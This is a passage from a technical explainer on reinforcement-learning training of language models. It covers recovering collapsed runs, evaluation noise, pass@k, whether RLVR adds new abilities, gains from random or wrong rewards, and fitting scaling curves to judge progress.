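The safest response is to stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the first warning sign. A checkpoint from just before the reward fell may already be damaged, since entropy or the number of turns can change before the reward does. The optimizer's running statistics should also come from the earlier checkpoint, because statistics saved after a gradient spike still reflect it.

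The next run should change only one thing. *DAPO* warns that even small differences in data or settings can grow during training, so if several things change at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered. If the budget allows, a second run should continue from the same checkpoint with no changes. If that run also avoids the failure, the fix may have made no difference.

Restarting a run is sometimes enough to fix it, as it was for some of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs. If the failure keeps returning, the cause is probably in the setup, for example in the data, the settings or the sampler-trainer gap.

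There is little evidence on whether a collapsed run recovers if training continues. Verma argues that waiting makes entropy collapse worse, because each update reinforces the same narrow set of answers, but did not test this by running collapsed models for longer. The clearest example is the GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B from the experiments on numerical mismatch. Its reward partly recovered from its first fall but later dropped to near zero, so the recovery did not mean the fault was gone.

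A run is especially unlikely to recover once the answers within each group all receive the same reward. It then has almost nothing to learn from until its questions or sampling change, unless the loss has another term, such as a KL penalty.

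## Judging whether the trained model has improved

A training run can finish without any sign of failure and still leave the model no better. Chance alone can produce a gain of several points between the scores before and after training, and so can a badly prompted starting model.

### Noise from small tests and single runs

AIME has only 30 problems. If a model answers each problem once and gets half right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. Many published differences between GRPO variants are smaller than that.

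Part of this error comes from sampling and part from the choice of problems. Suppose a model solves ten of the 30 problems 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10% of the time. Its score on one pass has a standard error of 6.9 points from sampling alone. Averaging over 32 answers per problem cuts this to 1.2 points. But a different set of 30 problems might be easier or harder, which adds an error of about 6 points that repeated sampling can't remove. If two models answer the same problems, much of this second error cancels, so it is best to compare them problem by problem. Using more problems reduces both errors. In one of Verma's comparisons, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

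Repeating the same training setup can also give different results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran training with randomly assigned rewards 16 times from the same checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One run raised accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Runs with correct rewards usually vary much less, as Khatri and colleagues found when they repeated their final recipe three times. Still, a single run can't show how much of a gain came from the method rather than luck.

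### A fairly prompted starting model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and correct rewards for 300 steps. Its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 29.1 points, from 49.4% to 78.5%. But the team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that changing the prompt to LaTeX placeholder text unrelated to mathematics raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. Measured from that starting point, the gain from training is only about 10 points.

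Other re-evaluations support this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirmed that Qwen base models score much lower with their official chat template than without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores from several reinforcement learning papers with other evaluations of the same base models with simple, standard prompts. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

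They concede that giving worked examples only to the base model isn't entirely fair. The right baseline depends on the claim. A measurement of what training changed should give both models the same prompt, token limit and answer extractor. A claim that the trained model has gained a new ability requires it to beat the base model when the base model is given the best prompt that takes little effort to find.

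### Pass@k

Accuracy on one attempt doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or has only become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Pass@k helps to separate the two. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

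The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 16 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k=8$, it is 3,003/12,870, so pass@8 is 0.77. Putting the observed accuracy of 2/16 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 0.66, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

At large $k$, pass@$k$ depends mostly on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 80% and never solves the second. Training has raised average accuracy from 11% to 40% but lowered pass@256 from 99.7% to 50%.

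### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many real models. They compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics models came from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

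They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from the competition dataset Omni-MATH. The last four columns give scores on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on 500 from MATH:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
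| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 450 of training, the model no longer solved about 43 of the held-out Omni-MATH problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot take a model beyond what its base model can already solve, and that training only makes the model find those solutions more often. They also argue that the RLVR-trained model's answers were ones the base model was already likely to write, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. Unlike RLVR, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy at every $k$.

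There is good evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but the results don't show that this is inevitable. Early in training, all six algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model on MATH when given 256 attempts per problem, and PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ also did so on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. The decline appeared mainly as training continued on the same 2,000 problems. The drop in entropy explains only part of the decline, because raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between their scores.

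### Longer training and wrong reasoning

*ProRL* (2025) reports that longer training can produce solutions that the base model cannot. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. A KL penalty, policy resets and entropy controls kept the run stable. The penalty probably did not widen the range of problems solved, since Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The more varied tasks are a more plausible cause, but it would take another experiment to separate their effect from that of longer training.

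Another objection is that base models can reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

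Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it had solved in under 5% of attempts. On AIME, the figure was 5 out of 6 for the base model and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base model's successes, although the check covered few AIME problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding problems, which are hard to solve by guessing.

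### Whether training adds abilities

Newer evidence suggests the answer depends on the task. In the synthetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, pass@128 rose only on problems beyond the pretraining range. Guessing can't explain that gain, because they counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. On most mathematics benchmarks, accuracy on one attempt rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

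They then used a language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

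Their theory shows how pass@k can rise without any new strategy. In a simplified model, training keeps only the strategies that the training problems favor and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose that only binary search solves a certain question and that the base model uses it in 0.1% of attempts. If training removes other strategies that made up half of all attempts, binary search's share doubles to 0.2%, and pass@1024 rises from 64% to 87%. If training removes binary search instead, pass@1024 falls to zero. Because the simplified model assumes a fixed set of strategies, it can't show that real training never creates new ones.

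Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a base model could write almost any solution given enough attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, it has added a useful ability, even though it has only changed probabilities. Pass@k can settle the question only for the number of attempts evaluators are willing to run.

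### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The main experiment in *Spurious Rewards* tested how much of a gain depends on the reward being correct. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each of the five rewards below. For the run with wrong labels, they used only the questions whose most common answer was wrong.

| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH (points) |
|---|---|
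| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of these models, the rewards that ignored correctness changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

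Much of Qwen's gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to over 95%. Just making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code doesn't explain the whole gain, however, because Qwen's MATH score rose just as much when the team rewarded answers that matched wrong labels only if they contained no Python.

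### Competing explanations

Shao, Li and colleagues propose that clipping explains how a random reward can change a model systematically. Without clipping, the updates would cancel on average, because each token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. If a token's ratio has risen to 1.5, an advantage of +1 gives a gradient weight of 0 and an advantage of −1 gives −1.5, so the average is −0.75. At a ratio of 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and 0, and the average is +0.25. Clipping thus pulls tokens back towards their earlier probabilities. A token whose probability started above 0.83 can't reach the upper limit of 1.2, so clipping can only pull it upward. Over many updates, this strengthens whatever the model was already likely to do.

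Without clipping, 650 steps of training did not reproduce the rise in code or accuracy, though some unclipped runs with other random seeds improved by chance. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* proposes clipping as the explanation and warns that such gains need not reflect real ability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They attribute the gains to stronger models writing fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. This may explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve, since a random reward penalizes correct answers as often as it reinforces them.

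A third explanation is that the test problems were in the pretraining data, which is called contamination. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, which would explain why it didn't recite them before that training.

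Learning the expected format probably accounts for some of the gain too. Rewarding responses just for containing a boxed expression produced almost half as much improvement as rewarding correct answers.

The most informative later experiments, by Mao and colleagues, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't explain the gains. They also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more, so the quality of the sampled answers can't be the only cause of the gains.

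Another experiment replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the instruction was removed as well, no run ever scored above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions, so training must have brought out abilities and habits it already had. But these are the best results, and with 32 random runs, some will do well by luck.

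Contamination, clipping and format may each contribute to gains in different models. A paper that reports a gain on Qwen can guard against all three by adding a run with random rewards, a second model family and problems written after the models' training data was collected.

### Telling a slow run from a finished one

Accuracy that has almost stopped rising can mean that a run is near its limit, or that it is learning slowly. Khatri and colleagues separate the two with the same curve they used to compare losses. Written out in full, it gives the accuracy $R$ after compute $C$:

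$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. The following made-up runs both start at 20%. The first has $A=45\%$, $C_{mid}=2{,}000$ and $B=1.5$. The second has $A=70\%$, $C_{mid}=40{,}000$ and $B=1$.

| GPU-hours | Nearly finished run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.2% | 28.3% |
| 16,000 | 43.9% | 34.3% |
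| 32,000 | 44.6% | 42.2% |

Both runs gain 3.8 points of accuracy between 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours. Between 8,000 and 16,000, the first gains 1.7 points and the second gains 6.0. A single pass over AIME would be too noisy to show this difference. Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out questions, sampling 16 answers to each, which keeps the sampling error below half a point. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because including those early results made the fit unstable.

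Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. They also tested which choices change the ceiling and which only change how fast a run approaches it:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
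| CISPO's or GSPO's loss instead of DAPO's | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the samplers without waiting for a batch to finish | Similar ceiling, faster |
| Averaging rule and advantage normalization | Mostly speed |
| Groups of 8 to 32 with the same total batch | Almost none |

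Larger batches and longer answers both look worse at first, so a short comparison would lead to the wrong setting. The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that mainly affect speed isn't fixed, though. As with CISPO's loss, undoing most single choices in the finished recipe hardly moved the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues say that question selection mainly affects speed, yet in their test the ceiling rose when they stopped reusing questions that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

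Rising accuracy on questions held out from the training set doesn't guarantee progress on other tasks. In runs with small batches, held-out accuracy kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on outside benchmarks in 2026. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs. One was Khatri and colleagues' curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The other was a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a pattern Meta had reported for its model Muse Spark. Both fitted almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the run that also included code levelled off, as Khatri and colleagues' curve had predicted.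 Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. A good fit early in a run therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near, and the only sure test is to train for longer.
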